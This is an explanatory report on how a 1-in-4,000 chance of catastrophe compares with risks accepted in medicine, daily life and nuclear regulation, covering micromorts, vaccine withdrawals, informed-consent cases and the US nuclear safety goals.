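# How a 1-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe compares with the risks accepted in medicine, nuclear power and engineering

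## What does a 1-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe mean?

Risk analysts estimate how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do, and then a patient, regulator or engineer has to decide whether to accept the risk. Medicine, nuclear power and aviation have each developed fairly definite levels of risk that they accept and levels that they refuse. Those levels are useful for comparison when people disagree about a small probability of an enormous disaster. A 1-in-4,000 chance of something that kills most of humanity strikes some people as close to nothing and others as appalling. Nobody cancels a picnic over a 1-in-4,000 chance of rain, but an airline that ran 4,000 flights a day with that chance of a crash on each flight would lose about one aircraft every day.

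This report uses 1 in 4,000 as a fixed value for comparison, not as a forecast of a particular danger. It means the chance per year unless another period is given. The figure equals 0.025%, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the scientific notation that most of the technical literature uses. It is slightly more likely than a fair coin coming up heads twelve times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096. An event with this chance of happening each year would happen once every 4,000 years on average, if it could happen more than once.

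### The period, the event and the people exposed

A 1-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe means very little unless we know what period it covers, what event counts as the catastrophe and who is at risk. Many arguments about small risks arise because people leave one of these unspecified.

How dangerous a 1-in-4,000 chance is depends on the period it covers, as one published estimate shows. In *Assessment of the 2880 impact threat from asteroid (29075) 1950 DA*, Farnocchia and Chesley (2013), astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), calculated a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 4,000, that this asteroid, which is a little over a kilometre wide, will hit the Earth in March 2880. Their paper is about orbits, not about what risk people should tolerate. The estimate applies to one close approach on one date. Spread evenly over the 867 years between 2013 and 2880, it would be about 1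 in 3.5 million per year. A 1-in-4,000 chance every year is a much greater danger.

The same hazard looks worse when its risk is given over a longer period. In October 2022, during the war in Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in the next one to three months at about 0.02%, slightly below 1 in 4,000 (0.025%). If the danger had continued at the same rate for a year, the chance would have been between 0.08% and 0.24%, which is three to ten times as high as 0.025%. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, gives an American's chance of dying in a car crash as 1 in 9,395 a year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime.

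The event must be defined too, because the usual terms for very large disasters are loose. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that one definition of a global catastrophe starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while another starts at a tenth of the world's population, or 820 million of 8.2 billion people. Two people could therefore agree on "a 1-in-4,000 chance of global catastrophe" but have in mind death tolls that differ by a factor of about eighty.

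"Existential catastrophe" is even harder to define. It covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to. One open question is whether an event qualifies because of how things eventually turned out or because of how much it lowered humanity's prospects at the time. Headlines tend to reduce the term to extinction. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. His estimate included outcomes other than extinction, but an article about it was titled *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*.

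The chance of a nuclear strike on London differs from the chance that a particular Londoner will die in one. Risk analysts measure the danger to one person in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death, a unit introduced by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. In March 2022 Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying in London from a nuclear explosion within the next month at 24 micromorts, with forecasts from 7 to 61 after the group dropped the most extreme one on either side. The group put the chance of a strike on London over the same period at about 0.01%, or 100 in a million. The risk of death was roughly a quarter of that, presumably because some Londoners would survive the explosion or leave beforehand. For San Francisco and most other major cities, the forecasters would have given 12 to 16 micromorts.

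The risk of death from all causes in England and Wales in 2012 was about 24 micromorts per person per day, so the forecasters' estimate was equivalent to adding one ordinary day's risk of death to a Londoner's month.

### From a probability to a number of deaths

Comparisons between small risks of large disasters rely mostly on three quantities. Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills a particular person, usually stated per year. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

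If an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it is also 1 in 4,000, or 250 micromorts a year. The expected deaths are 8.2 billion divided by 4,000, or about 2 million a year. If the event would instead kill a tenth of humanity, and everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, each person's risk is 1/4,000 × 1/10, or 25 micromorts a year, and the expected deaths are about 200,000 a year.

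The table adds two smaller events with the same probability. The reactor accident is an invented example, with made-up numbers of neighbours and deaths.

| Event with a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 | Deaths if it happens | Individual risk per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 8.2 billion | 250 micromorts | about 2 million |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 820 million | 25 micromorts | about 200,000 |
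| 10 million people die, anywhere in the world | 10 million | 0.3 micromorts | 2,500 |
| A reactor accident kills 1,000 of its 100,000 neighbours | 1,000 | 2.5 micromorts for a neighbour, none for anyone else | 0.25 |

Each neighbour of the imaginary reactor faces about eight times the individual risk posed by the event that kills 10 million, although the reactor's expected deaths are ten thousand times lower. Expected deaths can be very low even when a small group of people each face a high risk, so regulators who care about fairness to those living nearby assess individual risk separately.

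Mistaking which event a probability refers to can reverse a comparison. Geier's article reported a claim that Americans were more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. The claim came from a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks, which used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, or 1,000 micromorts a year, against about 106 for car crashes. But the report also covered the death of a tenth of the population, and a 0.1% chance of that gives each person only 100 micromorts, slightly less than car crashes. According to Cook, who wrote about the affair for the bioethics site BioEdge, a mathematician went through the calculations and the statistic had to be qualified within days. A 1-in-4,000 chance is likewise more than twice the car-crash figure if everyone would die, but less than a quarter of it if a tenth would.

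Road deaths are probably the most useful single comparison for someone inclined to dismiss the 2 million expected deaths. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), published in July, gives 1.16 million road deaths worldwide for 2025. (WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a fact sheet from May, has an older estimate of about 1.19 million a year.) A yearly 1-in-4,000 chance that everyone dies therefore has an expected toll about 1.8 times that of the world's roads.

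The number of road deaths is roughly similar every year. The 2 million figure, however, is an average over outcomes in which nobody dies and outcomes in which everybody does, so there is no possible year in which 2 million people die of this cause.

If each of 8.2 billion people ran an independent 1-in-4,000 risk of a fatal accident every year, an average of 2.05 million would die annually, and the toll would vary little from year to year. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, would be the square root of 8.2 billion × 1/4,000 × 3,999/4,000, or about 1,400 deaths. If the risk came instead from a single catastrophe that kills everyone, with the same yearly probability, the individual risk would still be 250 micromorts and the expected deaths would still be 2.05 million. But the societal risk would be very different, because the standard deviation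 would be about 130 million deaths.

Someone who thinks every death counts the same, however many happen at once, has a reason to treat the two cases alike, at least as far as people now living are concerned. Others think a single loss of that size is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Regulators who share that concern can plot how often events killing N or more people occur, on a graph called an F-N curve, and set stricter limits for bigger events. A country can also rebuild a junction after a bad year on the roads, but it might not be able to make repairs after a catastrophe.

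### A probability for something that can happen only once

Car crashes happen often enough that we can estimate their probability by counting them. Any count of human extinctions must be zero, because nobody would be left to record one, so readers may reasonably wonder what a 1-in-4,000 chance of extinction means.

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, by a data scientist, sets out the two standard answers. One is the frequentist view, which treats a probability as a share of repeated trials, like the share of threes in many rolls of a die. Weather forecasts roughly fit this view, because a forecast of a 1-in-6 chance of rain can be checked against how often it rains on days with that forecast. Human extinction can't be repeated, so a frequentist needs a similar event that has happened many times. For asteroids, the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts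 on the Moon, and in 2022 he estimated the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for extinction by asteroid is 1 in a million, about 300 times higher, even though asteroids are one of the better-understood dangers.

Bayesians treat a probability as a statement about what somebody knows and expects. On the usual Bayesian account, a person who gives an event a 1-in-4,000 chance is committed to treating it as about as likely as those twelve heads in a row, and can be criticised for acting otherwise. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* takes the Bayesian view to mean that such numbers mainly rank dangers by likelihood, which seems too weak. The data scientist's other complaint, that past outcomes are too scarce to show whether numbers of this kind are the right size, is harder to answer.

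The impact probability for asteroid 1950 DA clearly describes what astronomers know about the asteroid. They track its orbit very precisely, but the asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives it off as heat, which pushes it very slightly (the Yarkovsky effect). The push adds up over centuries, and its direction depends on which way the asteroid spins. Farnocchia and Chesley first calculated an impact probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000. New radar observations then ruled out one of the two possible spin directions, and the probability halved to 1 in 4,000.

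The estimated chance of impact has changed a good deal before and since. The European Space Agency's notice *Impact threat analysis update completed for 1950 DA* gives a value as high as 1 in 300 after the first radar measurements in 2001, about 1 in 8,000 in 2015, and about 1 in 50,000 once the agency had used all measurements up to December 2021. By September 2026, JPL's figure was 1 in 3,000. The estimate changed by a factor of more than a hundred as astronomers learned more, while the asteroid continued to orbit the Sun as before.

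### Rates, targets and limits

People who ask whether a 1-in-4,000 risk is acceptable usually compare it with other numbers, which come in different kinds. An observed rate is how often something has happened. A design target is the level of risk that engineers or governments aim for. A limit is the level above which a regulator won't accept the risk, and it is sometimes legally binding.

The road figures contain two of these. The 1.16 million deaths are an observation, and the United Nations' goal of halving road deaths and serious injuries by 2030, compared with 2021, is a target. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said of road deaths that "none are acceptable". So anyone who begins an argument with "we already accept more than a million road deaths a year" is treating a count of deaths as permission for them. People do keep driving, which is perhaps a kind of acceptance,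 but it is inferred from behaviour and carries less weight than a standard that somebody set on purpose and can be asked to defend.

Even an observed figure can be a count or a rate. *WHO new data*, from the road-safety charity iRAP, reports that road deaths fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025, while deaths per head of population fell by 21%.

Limits and design targets differ from death rates because they apply to estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk, where the estimate can come from historical data, models or expert judgement. One of its examples is from British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. A plant could exceed that limit for decades without hurting anyone, or meet it and still have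 an accident. The paper's example from American aviation serves as a design target. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers argue from the design that an aircraft meets this target, whereas its crash record also reflects pilots' mistakes, bad weather and poor maintenance.

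Thresholds from different fields rarely share a unit. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a list posted on the forum LessWrong, gives 1 in 10,000 for several risks, including the risk per launch to a critical payload on a rocket, the yearly chance of core damage (serious overheating of the fuel) at an American reactor, and the lifetime risk from air pollutants for people living within 50 kilometres of a plant. A 1-in-4,000 yearly chance of catastrophe is two and a half times each of these numbers, but that ratio is close to useless because the periods or outcomes differ. A yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 adds up to about 1.7% over seventy years, more than 150 times the lifetime figure for pollutants. The reactor figure is also yearly, but it measures core damage, which may kill nobody.

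The aviation target of one in a billion is a chance per hour, while the test value of 1 in 4,000 is a chance per year. Comparing them without converting the units makes the test value look 250,000 times as high. An aircraft that flew for all 8,760 hours of a year, at exactly the permitted level, would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. The test value is about 29 times that.

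## How does it compare with risks accepted in medicine and daily life?

A yearly 1-in-4,000 chance that everyone dies gives each person a risk of 250 micromorts a year. Giving birth twice in the UK carries a slightly higher total risk, and two years of ordinary exposure to traffic in the US carries a slightly lower one. Many sensible people therefore accept about 250 micromorts for something they want. Patients and medical regulators sometimes refuse far smaller risks.

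### Risks of a similar size

Good recent figures exist for several familiar risks. For maternal deaths, the UK figures come from *Maternal mortality 2022-2024* (2026), by the National Perinatal Epidemiology Unit (NPEU) at Oxford, and the American rate comes from Hoyert's *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (2026). The Royal College of Anaesthetists' patient leaflet *Risks and side effects* covers general anaesthesia and surgery. *Social inequalities in patient outcomes after total hip replacement surgery for osteoarthritis* (Patel, Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2026) followed 448,184 people in England who had a hip replaced between 2007 and 2017. The road figures come from *Quick Facts 2024*, by the American road-safety agency NHTSA, and the skydiving figure comes from *How Safe is Skydiving?*, by the United States Parachute Association (USPA).

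| Risk of death from | Unit | Micromorts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skydiving, US, 2025 | one jump | 4.6 | USPA |
| General anaesthetic, UK: the anaesthetic itself | one operation | 10 | Royal College of Anaesthetists |
| Road traffic, US, 2024, including pedestrians | one year, average resident | 115 | NHTSA |
| Childbirth, UK, 2022–24 | one pregnancy and the six weeks after | 128 | NPEU |
| General anaesthetic, UK: complications of the surgery | one operation | 140 | Royal College of Anaesthetists |
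| Childbirth, US, 2024 | one live birth | 179 | Hoyert |
| **A 1-in-4,000 chance that everyone dies** | **one year** | **250** | **test value** |
| Childbirth, US, 2024, women aged 40 and over | one live birth | 623 | Hoyert |
| Motorcycling, US, 2024 | one year, average registered motorcycle | about 670 | calculated from NHTSA |
| Any cause after a hip replacement, England | 90 days | 3,800 | Patel and colleagues |

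At these rates, 250 micromorts is the risk of death in 54 skydives, 25 general anaesthetics (counting only deaths from the anaesthetic), about 890 miles on a motorcycle, or about 24,000 miles in a car.

Most of the medical risks come from a single event, while the test value applies every year. Someone exposed to it for forty years would face a total risk of about 1%, or 10,000 micromorts, about the same as nearly eighty births in the UK. A patient who agrees to one operation with a 1-in-4,000 chance of death has accepted only about a fortieth of that risk.

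The averages also hide large differences between people. For Black American women, the risk of dying in childbirth is 448 micromorts, rising to 1,478 for those aged 40 and over. In the UK, Black women are nearly three times as likely to die as White women. The risk of surgery varies even more. An audit by British anaesthetists recorded 8 deaths among 9,971 urgent operations, or about 800 micromorts, although *Perioperative cardiac arrest deaths in low-risk patients* warns that a few reporting errors could distort such small numbers.

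Hip replacement has the highest figure, but it needs the most careful interpretation because it includes deaths from every cause. The patients' average age was 70. People of about that age in England die at a rate of roughly 1.5% a year, or about 3,700 micromorts in 90 days, so we would expect a similar number of deaths without surgery. The operation probably does add some risk, though, because surgeons screen patients and tend to operate on the healthier ones. The figure also depends on how long deaths are counted. The Irish National Orthopaedic Register gives a death rate below 0.1%, or 1,000 micromorts, for joint replacements between 2015 and 2024, but it counts only the first 30 days and includes other joints.

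The risk of cardiac arrest in patients given an anaesthetic is accepted in medicine and is fairly close to 1 in 4,000, though about 30% higher. The Association of Anaesthetists' *National analysis shows that 1 in 3000 patients experience cardiac arrest* reports 881 cardiac arrests among 2.71 million anaesthetics in the UK between June 2021 and June 2022, or about 1 in 3,100. Many of those patients survived, so the risk is not equivalent to a 1-in-4,000 chance of death. Of the 235 whom doctors had graded as healthy or only mildly ill, 200 survived, according to Cook and colleagues.

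Counts of deaths in childbirth, like counts of road deaths, don't show that anyone finds those deaths acceptable. The British government aimed to halve maternal deaths in England between 2010 and 2025, but the UK rate in 2022–24 was 20% higher than in 2009–11. Road risk also differs greatly between countries whose people presumably value their lives about equally. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* gives 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles in Great Britain for 2024, against 11.9 in the US. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports 1,538 road deaths in Great Britain in 2025, or about 23 micromorts per person, roughly a fifth of the American risk.

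The American figure is also falling. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024. But Americans probably did not become less willing to accept risk by the same percentage.

### Two vaccines with very small risks

Medical regulators have restricted products over risks much smaller than 250 in a million. In August 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By July 1999 doctors had reported a cluster of infants with intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside the next part and blocks it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in the vaccine's use. In October its advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off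 the market.

The vaccine is usually estimated to have caused about 1 extra case of bowel obstruction per 10,000 vaccinated infants, or 100 in a million. In a 2001 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Murphy and colleagues estimated the risk at between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474. The higher of these is close to 1 in 4,000. Most infants with the condition recover if they reach a hospital quickly, although some need surgery, so the risk of death from the vaccine was much lower than the risk of obstruction.

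In the United States, rotavirus killed perhaps 20 to 60 children a year out of about 4 million born. It also put tens of thousands in hospital, so the vaccine had benefits there too, but American children with severe diarrhoea could usually get fluids and survive. In poor countries many could not. Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that about 1 child in 293 worldwide died of rotavirus by the age of five, most of them in the poorest countries. Even a vaccine that caused intussusception in 1 infant in 10,000, with every case fatal, would have prevented many more deaths there than it caused, if it worked reasonably well. The American decision is therefore hard to defend for the world as a whole, because the manufacturer's withdrawal ended the use of the vaccine and the next rotavirus vaccines did not arrive until the mid-2000s.

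The UK's decision about AstraZeneca's covid vaccine in 2021 shows how the balance between risk and benefit can change within one country. The vaccine caused a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets. By 31 March the British medicines regulator had received reports of 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses, or about four cases and one death per million.

The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, at Cambridge, then compared the harm with the benefit at each age. It counted the intensive-care admissions for covid that the vaccine would prevent over sixteen weeks and set them beside the clotting cases it would cause. These were the results for a period when few people were catching the virus:

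| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented, per 100,000 people | Serious clotting cases caused, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

The vaccine prevented about seventy intensive-care admissions for every clotting case among people in their sixties, but caused slightly more harm than it prevented among people in their twenties. On 7 April the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 get a different vaccine where one was available, and a month later they extended the advice to healthy adults under 40.

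The clotting risk for people in their twenties was 11 in a million, less than a twentieth of the test value, and most people with the condition survived. But it was large enough to matter because those people had little to gain and could have another vaccine. At a higher level of infection, the Winton Centre's estimate of the benefit for the same age group rose to 2.2 admissions per 100,000, twice the harm. The vaccine was no safer in that case, but catching covid was more likely. (The calculation also left out any protection that vaccinated young people gave to others.)

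Doctors and regulators weigh a treatment's risk against its benefit for a particular group of patients and against the group's alternatives. No single limit on risk, such as 1 in 10,000, could have produced these decisions and also allowed hip replacements.

### A stricter limit for impurities

Medicine does have some fixed numerical limits. Drug regulators and manufacturers agree technical standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose guideline M7 covers mutagenic impurities, traces of DNA-damaging chemicals that remain in a medicine after manufacture or form as it breaks down. For most of these impurities, M7 permits a daily dose that corresponds to an extra lifetime cancer risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a list of safety thresholds from many industries, includes this limit alongside targets for bridges, dams and reactors.

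The guideline converts the risk into a measurable amount, by default 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment. Toxicologists derived this allowance from animal experiments on many chemicals. For each chemical, they took the dose at which half the animals developed tumours and assumed that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. They then chose an allowance low enough to cover nearly all the chemicals. A few unusually potent groups, such as the nitrosamines, need their own lower limits. The 1-in-100,000 figure is therefore a theoretical upper estimate, and such a small effect could not be detected by counting cancers among patients.

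A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, spread over seventy years, is about 1 in 7 million a year. The test value of 1 in 4,000 a year is 1,750 times as high, and it is a chance of death, whereas many people survive cancer. Why would a regulator worry about a trace of impurity in a tablet when the same patient might accept thousands of micromorts from an operation?

The impurity doesn't benefit the patient, and the manufacturer can usually remove most of it. The risk of a needed treatment, by contrast, often comes from what makes it work. A surgeon can't replace a hip without cutting into the patient, and many cancer drugs kill tumour cells by damaging DNA. M7 accordingly does not apply to medicines for advanced cancer, and it allows larger daily amounts of impurity in medicines taken for a short time.

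Both standards applied in 2018 to valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, after a nitrosamine was found in some batches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from those batches every day for four years, one of them might develop cancer as a result. That lifetime risk was more than twelve times the usual limit, and manufacturers recalled the tablets. But the FDA told patients to keep taking them until they had a replacement, because stopping suddenly was more dangerous.

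### What a patient must be told

A patient can make this comparison only if the doctor mentions the risk. In two well-known judgments, courts rejected the idea that a doctor may leave out a risk solely because it is rare.

Maree Whitaker, an Australian, had been almost blind in her right eye since a childhood injury. In 1984 the surgeon Christopher Rogers operated on that eye, mainly to improve its appearance and perhaps its sight. She then developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation in which injury to one eye damages the other, and lost nearly all the sight in her good eye. The chance of this was about 1 in 14,000, or 71 in a million. Whitaker had asked many questions about complications and was worried about her good eye. She had not asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and Rogers did not mention that risk.

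In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia decided that a surgeon should have warned a patient with only one working eye about a 1-in-14,000 chance of losing sight in it. The court called a risk "material" if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knew or should have known that this patient would. Someone in her position has an obvious reason to care about that risk, whereas the same chance of a small scar would hardly matter.

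The UK Supreme Court adopted much the same test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders become stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because severe injury to the baby was very unlikely and partly because she thought most women, if told, would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did become stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

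According to the evidence in the case, 9% to 10% of births to diabetic mothers involve shoulder dystocia, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases lead to the worst injuries, from loss of oxygen. The risk of such an injury is therefore less than about 1 in 10,000 births to diabetic mothers. The court found that the obstetrician should have discussed the danger, and said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". But it could also rely on the much higher chance of dystocia, which is itself a serious obstetric emergency, so *Rogers* is the clearer case about a rare event.

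British anaesthetists have since debated how far the duty extends. Cook and colleagues think there is a strong argument for telling patients about any risk of death, even though the anaesthetic itself kills only about 1 in 100,000 healthy adults having routine surgery. The Royal College of Anaesthetists and the Association of Paediatric Anaesthetists of Great Britain and Ireland published their *Clarification statement on consent and risk of death in children* (2022) after a child's death during a scan led to new guidance. Some doctors were anxious about having to raise the risk of death with the parents of apparently healthy children.

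Neither judgment sets a level at which an operation becomes too dangerous. A patient told of a 1-in-4,000 risk may accept it, and another with the same illness may refuse.

### Why a patient might accept 1 in 4,000

Suppose an illness has a 1-in-100 chance of killing a patient within a year, and an operation with a 1-in-4,000 chance of death would cure it. Refusing the operation exposes the patient to 10,000 micromorts, while accepting it exposes them to 250, so the operation is by far the safer choice. The numbers are invented, but patients make this kind of comparison all the time.

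A treatment can be worth some risk even if it doesn't prolong life. Hip replacements mostly relieve pain and help people to walk, and the Irish National Orthopaedic Register found that patients' quality of life was still much better two years after surgery. The patient both takes the risk and gets the benefit. Some people would accept a 1-in-4,000 chance of death for that improvement, and it would be strange to call them irrational.

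Consent matters separately from whether a risk is worth taking. A surgeon who operated without asking would do wrong even if the operation was a good bet and went perfectly. This is partly because the patient may know things the surgeon doesn't, such as how much the pain matters, but mainly because it's the patient's body and life, and people have the right to refuse even a good bet.

### Starr's attempt to measure the value of choice

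In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much people's acceptance of a risk depends on whether they choose it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science*, he assumed that society had already reached a roughly acceptable balance of risks and benefits through trial and error. If so, accident statistics would show what risks people were willing to accept, without any need to ask them. Economists call this the revealed-preference method.

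Starr measured risk as the chance of death per person per hour of exposure and plotted it against benefit. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and private flying, he valued the benefit at what the average participant spent on them. For involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's income. His main finding was that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks that bring the same benefit. The acceptable risk also rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The ordinary chance of dying from disease, about one in a million per hour, seemed to serve as a yardstick for voluntary risks.

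If a thousandth of that yardstick is a rough guide for involuntary risks, the limit is one in a billion per hour, the same as the aviation target. The test value is again about 29 times as high. It looks modest compared with the risk from disease, but much too high to impose on people unless it brings a very large benefit. This is only a crude use of Starr's result, because his limits varied with the benefit.

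Starr's method has serious problems. A skydive carries 4.6 micromorts, but the risk per hour depends heavily on whether timing starts at the jump or at takeoff. Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results were very sensitive to the assumptions and to how the numbers were handled. The factor of 1,000 is therefore not very reliable as a precise figure.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues also objected to the assumption that accident rates show what society finds acceptable. People may live with a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it or have no power to change it. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and several other characteristics. The participants thought many existing risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile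 with that assumption. They accepted higher risks from activities that were voluntary or more beneficial, as Starr had found, but also when the risks were familiar, well understood or under a person's control.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein later suggested that much of the apparent dislike of involuntary risks came from other features those risks tend to have, such as being uncontrollable or able to kill many people at once. Hunting is a voluntary risk, but hunting accidents also kill only one or two people at a time. If someone objects to a nuclear plant but hunts every autumn, accident statistics alone can't show which difference matters to them.

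Of these features, familiarity is the least convincing reason to accept a risk, because being used to a danger doesn't make it smaller. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones" (*AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, September 2026). He said, as an example, that people think of airlines as dangerous compared with cars, and he expected the same reaction to artificial intelligence, which people neither understand nor feel they control. A new danger may still deserve more caution if its estimated size is more likely to be wrong.

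The critics weaken Starr's case that choice alone leads people to accept risks 1,000 times greater. But their arguments don't make a 1-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe any easier to accept. Such a risk is involuntary for nearly everyone, uncontrollable and able to kill vast numbers at once, so it has whichever of these features explains people's reluctance.

### When the risk falls on everyone

Not all of a patient's reasons for accepting a 1-in-4,000 risk apply as well to a danger that threatens all of humanity. The first difference is that the patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit. An asteroid benefits nobody. A dangerous technology might bring large benefits, but they would reach people unequally, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill people who had gained nothing from the technology.

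Refusing a technology may also lead to deaths, so its risk has to be compared with the number of deaths it would prevent. Dividing the world's 1.16 million annual road deaths by its population gives about 141 micromorts per person per year. A yearly 1-in-4,000 chance of killing everyone is 250 micromorts per person, so a technology that carried this risk but abolished road deaths would still increase the average person's risk of death. A technology with the same risk that prevented a thirtieth of all deaths, which number about 60 million a year, would roughly break even for people now alive. In the AstraZeneca decision, the advisers compared the vaccine with other vaccines as well as with no vaccine. Similarly, if a slower or safer version of a technology would bring most of the same benefits, the deaths that both would prevent are no reason to choose the dangerous one. Whether any benefit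 could justify a risk to all humanity is discussed later in this report, under advanced AI.

Of the reasons for accepting medical risks, consent is the hardest to apply to a worldwide danger. A patient can avoid the risk of surgery by refusing it, but a person who objects to a worldwide danger is still exposed to it. Even if most people agreed to the risk, it would also fall on those who didn't and on young children, who can't consent. Nobody imposes a natural hazard, so nobody is at fault for the lack of consent, and the practical question is how much to spend on reducing the risk. When people create the danger, someone has made the decision for everybody else. Governments let companies impose some risks on the public without asking each person, but they usually set much stricter limits on those risks than a patient might accept from a surgeon.

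## What chance of an accident do nuclear regulators accept?

American regulators want the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's fuel to be below 1 in 10,000. British regulators won't tolerate a plant that gives any member of the public a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000. The test value of 1 in 4,000 is two and a half times as high as either, although the American number measures damage to a machine and the British one measures deaths. It is also very close to the rate at which power reactors have actually melted down, which is five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.)

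Nuclear power is a closer comparison for a worldwide danger than surgery is, because most people who live near a nuclear plant never agreed to its risks. Severe accidents are also so rare that regulators have to rely on calculated estimates rather than counts alone.

### The American safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress never defined the phrase. For about twenty years regulators imagined bad accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection, without estimating how likely the accidents were. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started work on numerical safety goals after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in 1979. According to the NRC's 2025 history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*,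 an advisory committee of reactor experts drafted trial goals in 1980. The Commission adopted the final version in August 1986, after two drafts and a two-year evaluation.

The final goals begin with two general statements. The first is that people should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society should be no worse than that of generating electricity in other practical ways, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

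The Commission then expressed "no significant additional risk" as a percentage. For an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the chance of dying from cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying from cancer with any other cause.

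Current guidance for new reactors converts these rules into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million (0.5 micromorts) for prompt death and 2 in a million (2 micromorts) for cancer. These figures imply that the guidance is based on an American having about a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 1-in-500 chance of dying of cancer.

The Commission chose 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation. It thought this was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but it also said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many commenters from the industry had preferred 1%.

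To check these goals directly, an analyst has to predict the weather, the evacuation and the medical effects of radiation. The NRC therefore uses two simpler benchmarks, which describe the plant:

- The chance of core damage (serious overheating of the fuel) should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.
- The chance of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can get away, should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

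Most reactors sit inside a containment, a strong sealed building that should hold the radioactive material even if the core melts. If the containment fails in one core-damage accident out of ten, a plant with a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a large release. The plant meets the goal for prompt deaths if a large early release would kill no more than one in twenty of the people living within a mile, because 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 1 in 2 million, or 5 in 10 million. A share that low seems plausible, since the wind carries most of the material in one direction. In 1997, NRC staff used existing studies of plants to choose a release benchmark that would meet the prompt-death goal without being much stricter than necessary.

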